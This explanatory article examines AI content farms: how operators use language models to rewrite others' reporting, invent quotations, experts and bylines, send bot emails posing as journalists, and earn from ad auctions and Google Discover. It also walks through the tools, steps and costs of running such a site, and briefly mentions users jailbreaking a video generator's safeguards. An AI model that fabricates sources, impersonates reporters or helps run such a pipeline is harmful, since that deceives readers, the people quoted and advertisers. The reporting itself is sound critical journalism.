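# AI Content Farms and the Recycling of News: How Automated News Sites Work and What Repeated Summarising Does to Facts

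## What an AI content farm is

An AI content farm is a website that publishes large numbers of machine-written articles and looks like a news site staffed by human journalists. The operators usually want to make money from advertising, but sometimes to spread propaganda. Many of the articles are rewrites of other people's reporting. Other websites, search engines, chatbots and companies training new AI systems can then use these articles as source material.

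National Today is a typical case. In April 2026 it ran an article headlined "Taco Week Returns to Humboldt With Big Time Native Gathering" in its Eureka Today section, named after the main town of Humboldt County in northern California. Ryan Burns of the Lost Coast Outpost, a local news site, recognised it as an uncredited rewrite of a piece in the North Coast Journal, a local newspaper that regularly runs Taco Week as a promotional feature. The "Big Time" is the California Big Time and Social Gathering, a cultural celebration that local residents organise. The article quoted two people who do not exist, "Juana Hernandez, Local Taco Enthusiast" and a woman named Mia Redfeather.

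Harrison Dupré, in *A Prominent PR Firm Is Running a Fake News Site*, found that National Today, a site owned by the public relations firm TOP Agency, was recycling the work of newsrooms across the United States. Until about January 2026 the site had mostly been a calendar of novelty holidays. She tried to count the articles it published in a single day and lost track at around 300. Many lifted quotations that other reporters had obtained, without naming those reporters. One article said an astronaut called "John Doe" had dedicated a Moon crater to his late wife, "Jane Doe"; their real names were Reid and Carroll Wiseman.

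### The definition

The most widely used definition comes from NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells its data to advertisers and technology firms. NewsGuard calls a site an AI content farm when AI produced a substantial portion of its content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume from the presentation that people wrote it. NewsGuard uses software from Pangram Labs to detect AI content, and its analysts review the results and remove false positives. By March 2026 its list had 3,006 sites, though other counts are much higher. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports more than 15,000 in French alone.

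The requirement of substantial AI content separates these sites from ordinary plagiarism. Sara Rubin, who edits the Monterey County Weekly in California, noticed that a new site called Royal Eagle News was running stories very like her own paper's, in a few cases with the same quotations. She asked the people quoted. Two county supervisors and an advocate told her that Royal Eagle had never interviewed them, and the sheriff, whom the site listed as declining to comment, had never heard from it either. Rubin could not tell whether a person or a program had reworded the stories. The copying is equally unethical in both cases, but only a program would make Royal Eagle an AI content farm. (The site vanished within hours of her call to its creator.)

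The disclosure criterion excludes newspapers that are open about using AI. GBH News' *Local Gannett owned websites are using AI to help write articles* (2025) describes AI-assisted stories on local sites belonging to Gannett, the largest American newspaper publisher, since renamed USA Today Co. Each story ends with a note about the involvement of journalists. At Cleveland.com, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, "AI rewrite specialists" now do nearly all the writing for some reporters, and the paper's top editor announced this in a column. Much of the text in such papers may be machine-written, and readers would otherwise assume they were human newsrooms, but the publishers disclose that they use AI. However, a columnist at the Monterey County Weekly pointed out that the note on a calendar story in another USA Today Co. paper, bylined "AI-assisted reporter", did not explain how much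 the AI had done.

Some sites are openly automated. MyPG News, another site in Rubin's column, uses an AI agent to search the internet for stories and posts a few keywords with links to the originals. A list of links does not look like a reporter's work, so MyPG News does not meet the presentation criterion. The Dissent, which the San Francisco news site Mission Local investigated in August 2026, is harder to classify. It calls itself an "AI Newsroom" and publishes the names of the models it runs on and the sources it scrapes, but it also gives its AI agents human names, beats and biographies. When a spokesman for the city of Vallejo emailed the "tech reporter" Devon Park about an error, the reply offered a call, and he learned only later that Park was a program. A reader who sees only one article could easily assume that its author is human too. Under NewsGuard's criteria, only the disclosure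 keeps The Dissent from being a content farm.

NewsGuard also used to look for strong evidence that a site published without significant human oversight, and its tracker page, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues' *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, still lists this criterion. Such evidence was once easy to find. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, NewsGuard's analysts found early farms by searching for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, and the tracker page mentions chatbot error messages that operators had left in their articles. When operators remove these traces, an outsider can rarely tell whether an editor read an article before it was published, which is presumably why the newer definition leaves out oversight.

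The omission matters for borderline sites. Waugh (2026) reported in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one writer, who appears to make heavy use of AI, produces most of the business site Quartz, at more than 50 stories a day. A similar site with an attentive editor and no clear notice about AI would be listed under the newer criteria but not the older ones.

### Content farms before language models

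Content farms existed before AI tools could write their articles. Around 2010, companies such as Demand Media, the owner of the how-to site eHow, paid freelancers roughly $15 an article to write about whatever people were typing into search engines, and earned money from the advertisements that visitors saw and clicked. Google changed its ranking system in 2011 to push such pages down. Writers' pay also limited the business, since each article had to attract enough visitors to earn back its fee.

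To save money, website operators have for more than a decade stolen articles and disguised them with "article spinners", programs that replace words with synonyms so that the copy no longer matches the original. Charles Seife examined one such copy in Scientific American's *Don't Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage*. After the former basketball player Brandon Hunter died in 2023, Microsoft's news portal MSN carried the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". Seife found what was probably the original on a small basketball site, where the headline had "dead" instead of "useless". The MSN version also changed Hunter's 67 games to 67 "video games" and his career high of 17 points in a game to 17 "factors in a recreation".

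"Factors" can replace "points" in some sentences, and "recreation" can replace "game" in others, but the spinner swapped each word without regard to the sentence around it. MSN had published dozens of such articles within a week. Anyone who read past the headline could tell something was wrong.

### What language models changed

Seife then asked ChatGPT for an obituary of Hunter. The prose was clean and bland, but the obituary credited Hunter with setting up the Brandon Hunter Foundation, a charity for underprivileged young people, and Seife could find no sign that the charity existed. Readers could still work out the facts from the spinner's garbled wording, but few would think to check a claim like this in ChatGPT's readable text.

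Both results follow from how the programs work. A language model is a program that computes how likely each word, or fragment of a word, is to come next in a text. Its developers run it over an enormous amount of text and adjust its billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. To write, the program picks one of the likely next words, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Further training gets it to follow instructions such as "rewrite this article".

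In the obituary, "points" is far more likely than "factors" after "a career-high of 17", because the calculation takes in all the preceding text, which is about basketball. The model therefore does not make the spinner's mistakes. But obituaries of athletes often mention a charity, and the charity often bears the athlete's name, so a sentence about the Brandon Hunter Foundation is also quite likely. The calculation itself does not check whether the foundation exists.

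Such a statement is usually called a hallucination, meaning something a model produces that its source or the facts do not support. Developers have reduced the problem a good deal since 2023, partly by letting models search for information before they answer. The Taco Week article went wrong even though rewriting a news story should be especially easy, since the correct names are there to copy. Local features usually quote a participant or two, and Burns guesses that the program lacked the real organisers' names and used generic ones instead.

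Some errors may come from the software around the model. Harrison Dupré found the same apparently fabricated quotation, about damage to private property in San Francisco, in National Today stories about the Dallas Cowboys, a Boston biotech company and the mayor of New York. Because it recurs in unrelated stories, the quotation could well be part of the standing instructions that the operator sends to the model with every article, though only the operator could confirm this.

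The cost has fallen from the freelancer's $15 to almost nothing. In *Sloperation Down*, Harrison Dupré reports one operator's claim that a $10 domain name and some limited AI tools were enough to make a fake news site in under 20 minutes. People without the skill to do this can buy a finished site. Indicator's *Faked Up 6* describes a seller on the freelance marketplace Fiverr who offered automated news websites for $100. The old trade has also adopted the new tools. The Rural Blog (2024) quotes a newspaper columnist on Spin Rewriter, which can turn one article into 1,000 versions of supposedly human quality.

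### What the sites are for

The sites are hard to sort neatly by purpose because outsiders often cannot find out who owns them. Payne (2026), in *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'*, needed a full investigation to find out who was behind one site, the South Florida Standard. Still, most known cases fall into a few groups.

Many AI content farms make their money from advertising, mostly programmatic advertising, in which automated auctions fill the advertising space as a page loads, often without the advertiser choosing the site. The site is paid when the page loads, whether or not the article is true. In October 2025 a site that NewsGuard calls News 24 published a false story that Coca-Cola had threatened to end its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. NewsGuard saw advertisements for Expedia,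 AT&T and YouTube beside the story. In *Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl*, a fact-check for PolitiFact which calls the site News247, Briceño (2025) traced the claim to an article with no byline and no source for what it said the chief executive had said. She also found that other fake sites with the same colours and layout had republished it.

Other operators want a good position in search results. Search engines treat links from other sites, called backlinks, as a sign of importance, so the owner of a well-regarded site can sell links. The owner can also publish unrelated commercial pages on the site, where they rank higher because of its reputation. This is known as "parasite SEO" (search engine optimisation). *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026) describes a company specialising in this practice that replaced a dismissed journalist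 with an AI "ghost" reporter under the same name.

Content farms also buy old news titles for their reputation. The Ashland Daily Tidings in Oregon, founded in 1876, closed in 2023, and almost immediately a website reappeared under its name with eight supposed reporters. Haas (2024), in *AI slop is already invading Oregon's local journalism*, tracked down one of them, Joe Minihane, a British journalist who had been to Oregon once, on holiday. 404 Media found that the new owners of TUAW, a defunct blog about Apple, ran its archive through a summarising tool and republished the results under the names of former staff who had not written them. Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck* mentions one entrepreneur in Serbia with more than 2,000 such sites, including that of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily.

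The largest recent case is Brown Brothers Media, which bought working publications on subjects such as space travel and parenting and then filled them with thousands of AI articles a month. In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month across its network, according to *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026). Two weeks after that investigation came out, the company stopped publishing, at least temporarily (Harrison Dupré and Christian, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, 2026). Something similar may be happening around Philadelphia, where *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?* (Binswanger and Comber-Wilen, 2026) found that websites once connected to local papers credited journalists with stories they had not written.

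Propaganda sites are made to look like local news so that they seem credible. NewsGuard has linked 358 AI content farms to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe. The groups overlap. A farm called CitizenWatchReport published a false claim that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine, and Russian state media then spread it, regardless of the site owner's intent. National Today carries advertisements, but TOP Agency also promotes it to clients as a way to get publicity for their brands.

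### How generated text becomes input again

A farm's article can feed into further text by three routes: rewriting, retrieval and training.

The most direct method is to rewrite an existing story, usually one by a human reporter. North London News builds its articles from stories in local papers, including the Enfield Dispatch, and adds fake quotations and fake councillors, according to the Dispatch's *How AI is polluting the internet*. *A group of AI-generated local news websites is confusing British and American* (Tameez, 2026) reports that London News North took a Connecticut newspaper's story about a school becoming apartments for seniors and presented it as news from Enfield in London, though the story was about the American town of Enfield. Any site that rewrites these articles repeats their errors.

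Human writers can also repeat stories from AI-generated sites. *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI* was a blog post based on an article about the closure of 47 Alabama weeklies. It was later corrected because the newsroom that published the article appeared to be entirely AI-generated and the story did not seem to be real. Seife found what may be an early case of machines copying machines. The only online mention he could find of the Brandon Hunter Foundation was in an obituary on an apparent news site, which called it a "non-profit employer" that helped children "thru sports". The wording resembles the output of a spinner, so someone had probably run an obituary written by a language model through one.

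Search engines retrieve web pages, and many chatbots now do the same to compose their answers. The pages they retrieve can include a content farm's. In a 2024 audit, NewsGuard asked chatbots about 19 false stories from a Russian network of 167 sites that used AI to write their content. Of 570 answers, 152 contained explicit disinformation and another 29 repeated the false claim with a disclaimer, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the audit. The audit could not clearly distinguish what the chatbots had fetched from what they had learned in training. Newer chatbots still repeat false claims. NewsGuard's *Reports* put the rate at which 11 leading AI tools repeated false claims in the news at more than 28% in January 2026, although that test covered false claims from any source.

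Training is the slowest way for machine-written text to reach new language models. Companies that build these models collect text from the public web in bulk, and their filters catch only some of the machine-written pages. New models therefore learn partly from what older models wrote, including the mistakes. When developers repeat this over several generations with too little human text, the models' output can become less varied and less accurate, which researchers call model collapse.

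## How an automated news site is produced

In June 2024 a reporter at 404 Media, a technology news site with a staff of four, spent $365.63 on a website meant to automate his job. He hired a freelancer, who delivered the site, Prototype.Press, two days later. On 17 June it published 53 articles, while 404 Media publishes between two and six a day. The reporter's own work on it took less than an hour.

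The freelancer, Mohamed Sawah, advertised such sites on Fiverr for $100 but charged $250, because the basic package did not include AI. A year's hosting and the domain name cost $59.88, and a plugin (an add-on for WordPress, the software the site ran on) cost $42. Tax and fees made up the remaining $13.75. Sawah built the site by connecting tools that were already on sale, chiefly the WordPress Automatic Plugin, which copies posts from almost any website into WordPress. Its maker has sold it since 2011, and customers had bought almost 40,000 copies by the time of the experiment. Buyers used to connect it to an article spinner and can now use ChatGPT instead.

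### Choosing the stories

An automated site starts from a list of sources or subjects, which software turns into a queue of stories to write. Prototype.Press used RSS feeds, which are machine-readable lists of a website's newest articles. When Sawah asked what kind of tech news the site should carry, the reporter said "hard news" and that he liked 404 Media and The Verge. The reporter later saw in the site's control panel that it was also rewriting articles from Wired, CNET and the innovation section of Forbes.

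A feed contains everything its owner publishes, so one of the 53 articles was "Top Internet Service Providers in South Dakota", which is not hard news. A hoax or a joke in one of the feeds would have entered the queue just as easily.

Other operators start from what people are searching for. Sawah said that some of his clients' sites generate articles on particular keywords without copying any news site, and that others use the software to find "new trending topics". Advertising rates can also decide the subject. A Fiverr offer, *I will build an ai autoblogging website with chatgpt for passive income*, includes help in picking a "high-CPC niche", a subject for which advertisers pay a lot per click. Advertising rates may explain some odd changes of subject. Columbia Journalism Review's *When the Pink Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* ("pink slime" is a nickname for sham local news)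 reports that the Indian Defense Review, once the website of a peer-reviewed military journal, now runs pieces about signs of Atlantis and how to clean your windows.

Starting from a keyword is riskier than starting from an article because the model has no source text. Unless the operator gives it a search tool, every name and number comes from what it learned in training.

### Copying the source

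For each story in the queue, the plugin opens the link, copies the page and tries to extract the article as plain text, without the menus and advertisements around it. When this fails, some of the surrounding material stays in. Sawah showed the reporter 36 sites he had made. One of them, Lit Sports News, had copied an NBC Sports Chicago article word for word, including a line naming the insurance agent who sponsored it. Another, a crime blog, seems to occasionally repost material in Russian by accident.

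Other errors at this step are harder to spot. The program usually copies a page only once, so if the newsroom later corrects its story, the copy keeps the mistake. Some feeds contain only an article's opening lines, and if the program relies on the feed alone, the model has to write a full article from those lines.

### Rewriting

The model then receives the copied text with an instruction, normally the same for every article, which might read "Summarise this article in 400 words in a neutral news style". Operators rarely publish their instructions. The 404 Media reporter never saw Sawah's, but concluded from the results that Sawah had asked ChatGPT for a summary. The output is a new article that shares few phrases with the original.

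The reporter could find no factual errors in the rewrites, but he did find changes of voice and emphasis. He had written one story in the first person, and in the rewrite he became "the author", who "stumbled upon this issue while researching a story". The rewrite did not name him or link to his article, so readers could not tell who the author was. A model summarising an article tends to describe the article instead of the event, as a news story would.

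The model also added opinions. The reporter had plainly described how users got around the safeguards on Dream Machine, an AI video generator, to make pornography. The rewrite ended with a paragraph on the "complex nature of AI technology" and the need for developers and users to work together. The original had nothing like it, but many articles on Prototype.Press ended in much the same way.

Some distortions come from the operator's instructions. Jack Brewster described in the Wall Street Journal how he paid $105 for a site meant to support Bernie Moreno, the Republican Senate candidate in Ohio. Because the instruction to support Moreno applied to every article, praise for him turned up in sports news and obituaries.

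The most serious errors here are invented people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, found that the site News-USA Today had quoted five EFF experts within two months, none of whom existed. The cause may be the same as for the invented Brandon Hunter Foundation, since articles about digital rights often quote groups like EFF. An instruction to "include expert quotes" would make the problem worse.

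At least one site has since obtained real quotations by emailing people under the name of an invented reporter. In May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode received a press inquiry from a "Michael Chen", who would only do the interview in writing. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, put the email through an AI detector. The email, the reporter and nearly all of the publication's articles turned out to be machine-generated. The site had published nearly 100 articles quoting real people who had answered such emails. With this method a site doesn't need to invent experts, but it deceives the people it quotes, who think they are answering a journalist.

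### Authors, pictures and headlines

To look like journalism, an article needs an author. The operator gives a program a rough description and receives a name, a biography and a portrait. This deliberate falsehood can do more harm than a wrong detail in the text, because readers use the author's credentials to judge everything else. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, looked into two Space Daily authors, neither of whom exists. "Dr. Katherine Chen" had supposedly spent fifteen years designing systems for deep space missions, and "Dr. James Whitfield" was supposedly a researcher in aerospace medicine at the European Space Agency. The agency said it had no record of Whitfield working there.

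Some operators use a real person's name instead. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, a site called Sriwijaya News credits the television journalist Christiane Amanpour with dozens of articles a day, on subjects ranging from football to the price of Bitcoin.

Pictures can come from the source article or from an image generator. Sawah advised against generated images in 2024, saying they would cost more and were "not 100 % accurate", so Prototype.Press took its pictures from the sites it copied. Another of his sites used generated images, which included soldiers with deformed limbs and a thermometer with garbled numbers. Copied pictures avoid such errors, but they usually belong to someone else.

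The model also writes the headline, which is generally aimed at search engines. "AI Images in Google Search Results Have Opened a Portal to Hell" became "AI-generated images in Google Search Results have provided access to an alternate reality". The original was an obvious joke, but the new version reads almost like a factual claim. In the Dream Machine story, "Jailbreak" became "Hacked". Jailbreaking a model means getting it to ignore its rules, often by wording a request cleverly, while hacking suggests that someone broke into the company's computers. Article spinners make similar swaps, but the model's version is in good English.

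### Publication

The last program puts the finished article online at a set time. WordPress has a built-in scheduler, and *AutoPen* (Imran, 2025) describes a plugin that uses it to generate and publish posts automatically. In an ordinary newsroom, an editor reads the story before publication. Unless the operator adds a similar check, any mistakes from the earlier steps go online uncorrected.

An automated news site can keep running with little involvement from its owner. The reporter who owned Prototype.Press became uneasy about copying colleagues at other publications and hid the site from the public, but it continued to generate articles.

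Sawah told him that he always recommends crediting the original source, and that most of his clients use the generated text as a starting point for their own writing. He conceded that the generated articles were "not that great" but did not think they harmed the internet. The plugin's developer, Muhammad Atef, said that he does not encourage theft and that users are responsible for what they copy. Neither reply is unreasonable by itself, but together they leave only the client responsible, and in this case the client had not known which sites he was copying until he looked.

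### What an article costs

The $365.63 probably does not include the cost of writing the articles, because 404 Media already had an OpenAI account that the site could use. That cost is easy to estimate because companies charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A thousand tokens is about 750 English words. OpenAI's rate card lists a higher price for tokens that come out of the model than for tokens that go in.

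Suppose the source article has 1,000 words and the instruction 500. Together they come to about 2,000 tokens. A rewrite of 600 words is about 800 tokens. OpenAI's price list for developers puts GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its current main family, at $0.10 per million tokens in and $0.50 per million out. The article therefore costs:

(2,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $0.10) + (800 ÷ 1,000,000 × $0.50) = $0.0002 + $0.0004 = $0.0006

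At six hundredths of a cent per article, the 53 articles that Prototype.Press published on 17 June would cost about three cents. A year at that pace would cost less than $12, far less than the hosting. Demand Media once paid a freelancer $15 for one article, which would cover 25,000 articles at this rate.

The table gives the same calculation for other models. The 2024 price comes from LMMarketCap's *OpenAI API Pricing*, the GPT-5.6 Luna price from OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, and the Gemini price from Google. Google will double the Gemini price in January 2027.

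| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | One article | 53 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.0008 | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026) | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.0014 | $0.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna (September 2026) | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0006 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $0.0045 | $0.24 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.012 | $0.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.06 | $3.18 |

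The price of generating text has not been an obstacle for content farms since at least July 2024, when a cheap model could already write an article for less than a tenth of a cent. GPT-6 Luna therefore makes little difference to them, although Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, called its price "jaw-dropping" and noted that companies could now move routine summarising to a much cheaper model. Google has a free tier for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a small site might pay nothing.

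The estimate leaves out reasoning and images. Many newer models reason before they answer, and the customer pays for the reasoning tokens as output. If GPT-6 Luna reasoned for 2,000 tokens before each article, the cost per article would rise from $0.0006 to $0.0016. At OpenAI's rates, a generated image that takes 1,000 tokens costs three cents, about fifty times the estimate for the article.

Checking facts also costs more than rewriting an article. OpenAI's rate card lists web searches at $10 per thousand, so one search to confirm a name costs a cent, nearly 17 times the price of the rewrite. Even so, one search per article would have cost Prototype.Press only about 53 cents a day. An operator who skips this step saves little money and probably sees nothing to gain from accuracy.

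Producing an automated news site has become easier since 2024, mostly in the assembly. WordPress's plugin directory now includes tools such as *AutoWP*, which imports articles from feeds, rewrites them, adds a title and tags for search engines, and generates a picture. Freelancers have also added images to their packages. Hanzla's *I will create wordpress autoblog with chatgpt ai* offers articles, pictures and scheduled posting together.

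### Brown Brothers Media

A site like Prototype.Press has no reputation, and the reporter's site got almost no visitors. Brown Brothers Media solved this by buying sites that already had readers.

Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, founded the company in the early 2020s. According to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, they set up in Vietnam, where labour was cheap, and paid gig workers from there and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to produce articles in bulk. In September 2024 Justin Brown posted a video in which he said writers should be "scared right now" about AI. Former insiders told Harrison Dupré and Christian that the company had dismissed a large share of its writers months before.

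At first the company ran a handful of sites, several of which the brothers had started themselves. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* that the company bought more sites as it automated more. This makes sense, because with paid writers each new site would have needed its own budget for articles. Once the writing cost almost nothing, the main expense was buying the site, and struggling publications are often cheap. The purchases included Space Daily, which was more than 30 years old, the business site Silicon Canals and the lifestyle site VegOut. VegOut's founder, Maggie Ortlieb, had run it for about ten years, and said the new owners had turned it into "just another AI-written content website".

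The network's sites sometimes ran the same story repeatedly, with slight variations and very long, emotional headlines. These repeats crowded other publishers out of Google News. The sites also presented invented authors, such as Chen and Whitfield, as experts.

In a statement to Tangermann, the company admitted that until May 2026 its publications had used bylines that did not belong to real people, and that some of the credentials were false. "That was wrong," it said, adding that in May it had dropped these bylines, begun to correct or remove the older articles and published editorial standards. Futurism, the site that ran the investigation, says that mass deletions began after its reporters started asking questions. Both accounts could be true, since the investigation took months. The company admitted only that AI had assisted to varying degrees, while the reporters concluded that much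 of the text was entirely machine-written.

On 21 September, after the statement, Tangermann reported that Space Daily was still publishing nonsense. Harrison Dupré and Christian reported on 30 September that the company had stopped publishing. Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site και τα ανέθετε* (2026) reports that around the time publication stopped, the network's sites also disappeared from Google News, and even searches for their exact names no longer found them. The company may have stopped because of the publicity or because it had lost its visitors from Google. Most of its traffic seems to have come from Google, so that loss alone would have been reason enough.

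### The South Florida Standard

The South Florida Standard was much smaller, which made it more convincing. It published three stories every day, which is a lot for a new local newsroom but not impossible. Payne noticed that it even published four on Easter Sunday. It covered serious subjects, such as the state budget, deaths in state mental hospitals, and federal health workers who quit rather than accept assignments at Guantanamo Bay.

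The site's editor-in-chief and listed reporters did not exist. The editor, Sofia Delgado, was described as a bilingual mother of two, born and raised in Hialeah. The operators had generated portraits for the staff and filled their biographies with South Florida clichés. A few of these invented reporters had social media profiles, all created in early 2026, with no posts or followers. The operators took articles from real news outlets and ran them through AI before republishing them.

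The invented staff made the people who ran the site very hard to find. When Payne reached its administrators, they said they had not intended to plagiarise. This is hard to accept, because the site consisted almost entirely of other people's reporting, but it is not absurd. Sawah's client did not know at first that his site was copying Wired, and someone who buys or assembles a site from ready-made parts may not look closely at what goes into it. But inventing an editor with a home town and two children must have been deliberate.

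### Quartz

The Canadian software company Redbrick bought Quartz in 2025. Cris Tolomia, who appears to be an expert in digital marketing, now produces most of its website. Waugh counted at least 52 articles by Tolomia on 8 October 2026, about dog breeds for children, energy companies, cybersecurity, share prices and AI drug research. Most were rewrites of other outlets' stories. The site has no photograph or biography of Tolomia and no email address. The AI detector Made By Humans rated one Quartz feature as 100% AI-written. That is only one article and one detector, but the pace of publication is also evidence of AI writing.

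Waugh puts the total at around 20,000 words a day, or a little under 400 words per article. Publishing 52 articles in an eight-hour day leaves about nine minutes each to find the story, read it, check the result and publish it. One person can supervise a machine at that speed, but cannot do much reporting. At the prices in the table, a day's output would cost under $3 even with an expensive model such as GPT-6 Astra. Almost all the expense is Tolomia's time, and more checking would take more of it.

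Redbrick seems to have chosen this deliberately. Waugh notes that visits from Google and social media have fallen sharply, which makes it hard to earn money from articles on the open web, while newsletters go directly to people who asked for them. Quartz claimed more than a million newsletter subscribers when Redbrick bought it. The newsletters still appear to contain original journalism, and Quartz has recently launched a six-part investigative podcast about AI.

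## How the sites find readers and earn money

Quartz can rely on its newsletter subscribers, but most AI content farms have none. Their readers arrive from Google or a social network, open a page or two and leave, so the sites have to earn their money from the advertisements they show during that visit.

### The auction behind each advertisement

To carry advertising, an operator pastes a few lines of code from an advertising network into the site. The most common network is Google AdSense. As Brewster, Fishman and Xu noted in *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms* (2023), a NewsGuard report, Google promises site owners that the code "immediately starts working". From then on, the automated auction for each space works like this whenever someone opens a page:

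1. The reader's browser loads the page and runs the code. For each space, the code sends out an ad request, which gives the page's address, the size of the space, the reader's device and rough location, and often an identifier that connects the reader to earlier browsing.
2. An ad exchange, which is an online marketplace for advertising space, forwards the request to buying platforms. These hold the advertisers' instructions, such as "bid up to $3 per thousand views for people in Ohio who have looked at flights this week".
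3. Each platform checks the reader against its instructions and may send back a bid.
4. The exchange picks a winner, normally the highest bidder, and the browser displays that company's advertisement.

All this takes a fraction of a second. A bid of $3 per thousand views comes to 0.3 cents per view. Google has said that AdSense sites keep an average of about 68% of what advertisers spend, which would leave the operator with about 0.2 cents.

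More companies can take a share of the money when a large brand buys through an agency. Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads* describes a case in which the agency IPG bought space for the broker Charles Schwab through Google's buying platform and several exchanges. DoubleVerify, which checks where advertisements run, monitored the advertisements. They appeared on a "made for advertising" site, the industry's term for a site that exists mainly to hold advertisements. One reader saw 67 Schwab advertisements on a single page in less than ten minutes.

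### Why advertisers do not know where their money goes

Schwab probably never chose that page. Lafon, Evren and Robert (2026) explain in a report for the French Senate that digital advertising lets a company target people by age, interests or searches instead of picking a publication. An airline that bids to advertise to someone planning a holiday may reach that person on a newspaper's site and later on a content farm.

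Aude Favre, a journalist who co-directed a documentary on the funding of disinformation, told the senators that technical solutions exist but cost money, and that advertisers have no incentive to use them or even to find out where their money goes. She said that even government advertisements appeared on disinformation sites. Advertisers may have a little more incentive than she suggested, since the report also cites a study in Nature which found that consumers react badly to brands that advertise on misinformation sites. But consumers have to notice the advertisements first, and the brands usually don't know their advertisements are there.

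Even an advertiser that checks its list of sites can miss a content farm. DoubleVerify found a network of more than 200 sites, most of them AI-generated, with addresses such as espn24.co.uk, which could easily pass for a site of the sports broadcaster ESPN in a list of thousands.

The best-known evidence of brands advertising on these sites comes from Brewster and colleagues. In May and June 2023, NewsGuard's analysts browsed 55 AI content farms from four countries and found 393 advertisements from 141 large companies, including major banks, luxury department stores and a European supermarket chain. Google had served 356 of the ads. Every ad ran beside an article that still contained a chatbot's error message, so a glance at the page would have shown that something was wrong. NewsGuard wrote to 40 of the companies. Four replied, and all declined to comment.

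The analysts counted only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and only the advertisements they happened to see, so the real number of brands was almost certainly higher. The count does not include how much the brands spent, which may have been very little on any one site. NewsGuard did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check the list. NewsGuard also sells advertisers licences to its lists of sites to avoid and, since March 2026, to a continuously updated feed of AI content farms. It repeated the figure of 141 when it launched that feed, almost three years after the count.

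### Google Discover

These auctions start only when someone opens the page. Krug and Manach showed in *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (2025) that in October 2025, 77% of visits to a sample of French AI news sites came straight after a visit to Google. Jean-Marc Manach, the journalist at the French site Next who compiled the list of more than 15,000 AI news sites, considers Google Discover the main target of their operators.

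Discover is a personalised feed in Google's app and on Android phones that shows articles to people who have not searched for anything. According to the Google guidance quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Discover Help Document Updated With E-A-T Mentions & More*, automated systems choose articles to match each user's interests. Any page Google has indexed is eligible if it follows the content policies, and the publisher doesn't have to apply or add special tags.

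Discover mostly does not favour the same well-known publishers as Google's search results, so being eligible for it can help a new site. In December 2025 Andy Almeida, of Google's trust and safety team, showed a slide in Zurich that described Discover as having "minimal alignment to Search ranking". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2025), he explained afterwards that the Discover team wants to promote smaller publishers that may rank poorly in search, so it cannot rely only on signals that favour the most authoritative sites. The reporter wrote from memory, without a recording, but his account fits the slide.

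This helps both good new local newspapers and new content farms. Google has tried to distinguish between them. SEOPress (2026), which makes search tools for WordPress, describes a February 2026 Discover update that aimed to show more local and niche sites and less clickbait, starting with English-language users in the United States.

Once a page is eligible, its headline and picture have to attract clicks. Search Engine Land's *How to show up on Google Discover* reports that Google advises publishers against misleading or exaggerated titles. Under Google's *Discover content policies*, a page should not hold more advertising than content. Waugh reported in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (2025) that Discover still recommended frightening false articles in France, which said that banknotes would cease to exist in October 2025 and that the government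 would take money from savings accounts to finance the war in Ukraine.

Operators also publish in large volumes. Manach told Jordaan that he had seen a single byline publish 500 articles in a day, including several versions of the same story, to raise the chance that Discover or MSN would recommend one. In 2023 and 2024, early adopters in France sold YouTube tutorials on "how to hack Google Discover", which Manach thinks explains why the French market grew so quickly. By the summer of 2025, he says, almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most were AI-generated.

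### Search, social media and bought visitors

New sites struggle more in ordinary search, where links and reputation count for more, so many operators buy old sites, as Brown Brothers Media did. Nebojša Vujinović, the Serbian entrepreneur with more than 2,000 sites, started with a website for his own music as a DJ. In WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*, he describes how he went on to buy established websites, including one that had belonged to a closed restaurant.

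Operators can sometimes get an established web address without buying it from its owner. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a network that DoubleVerify named AutoBait. Many of its addresses had once hosted legitimate sites whose owners let the registration lapse, and one was connected to a financial blogger who had died. Old links still lead to these addresses, so they come with some visitors and a history visible to search engines.

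Google says publishers do not need to submit their sites to appear in Google News. 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* found several rewritten articles there, and Google replied that it does not focus on whether a human or an AI wrote an article.

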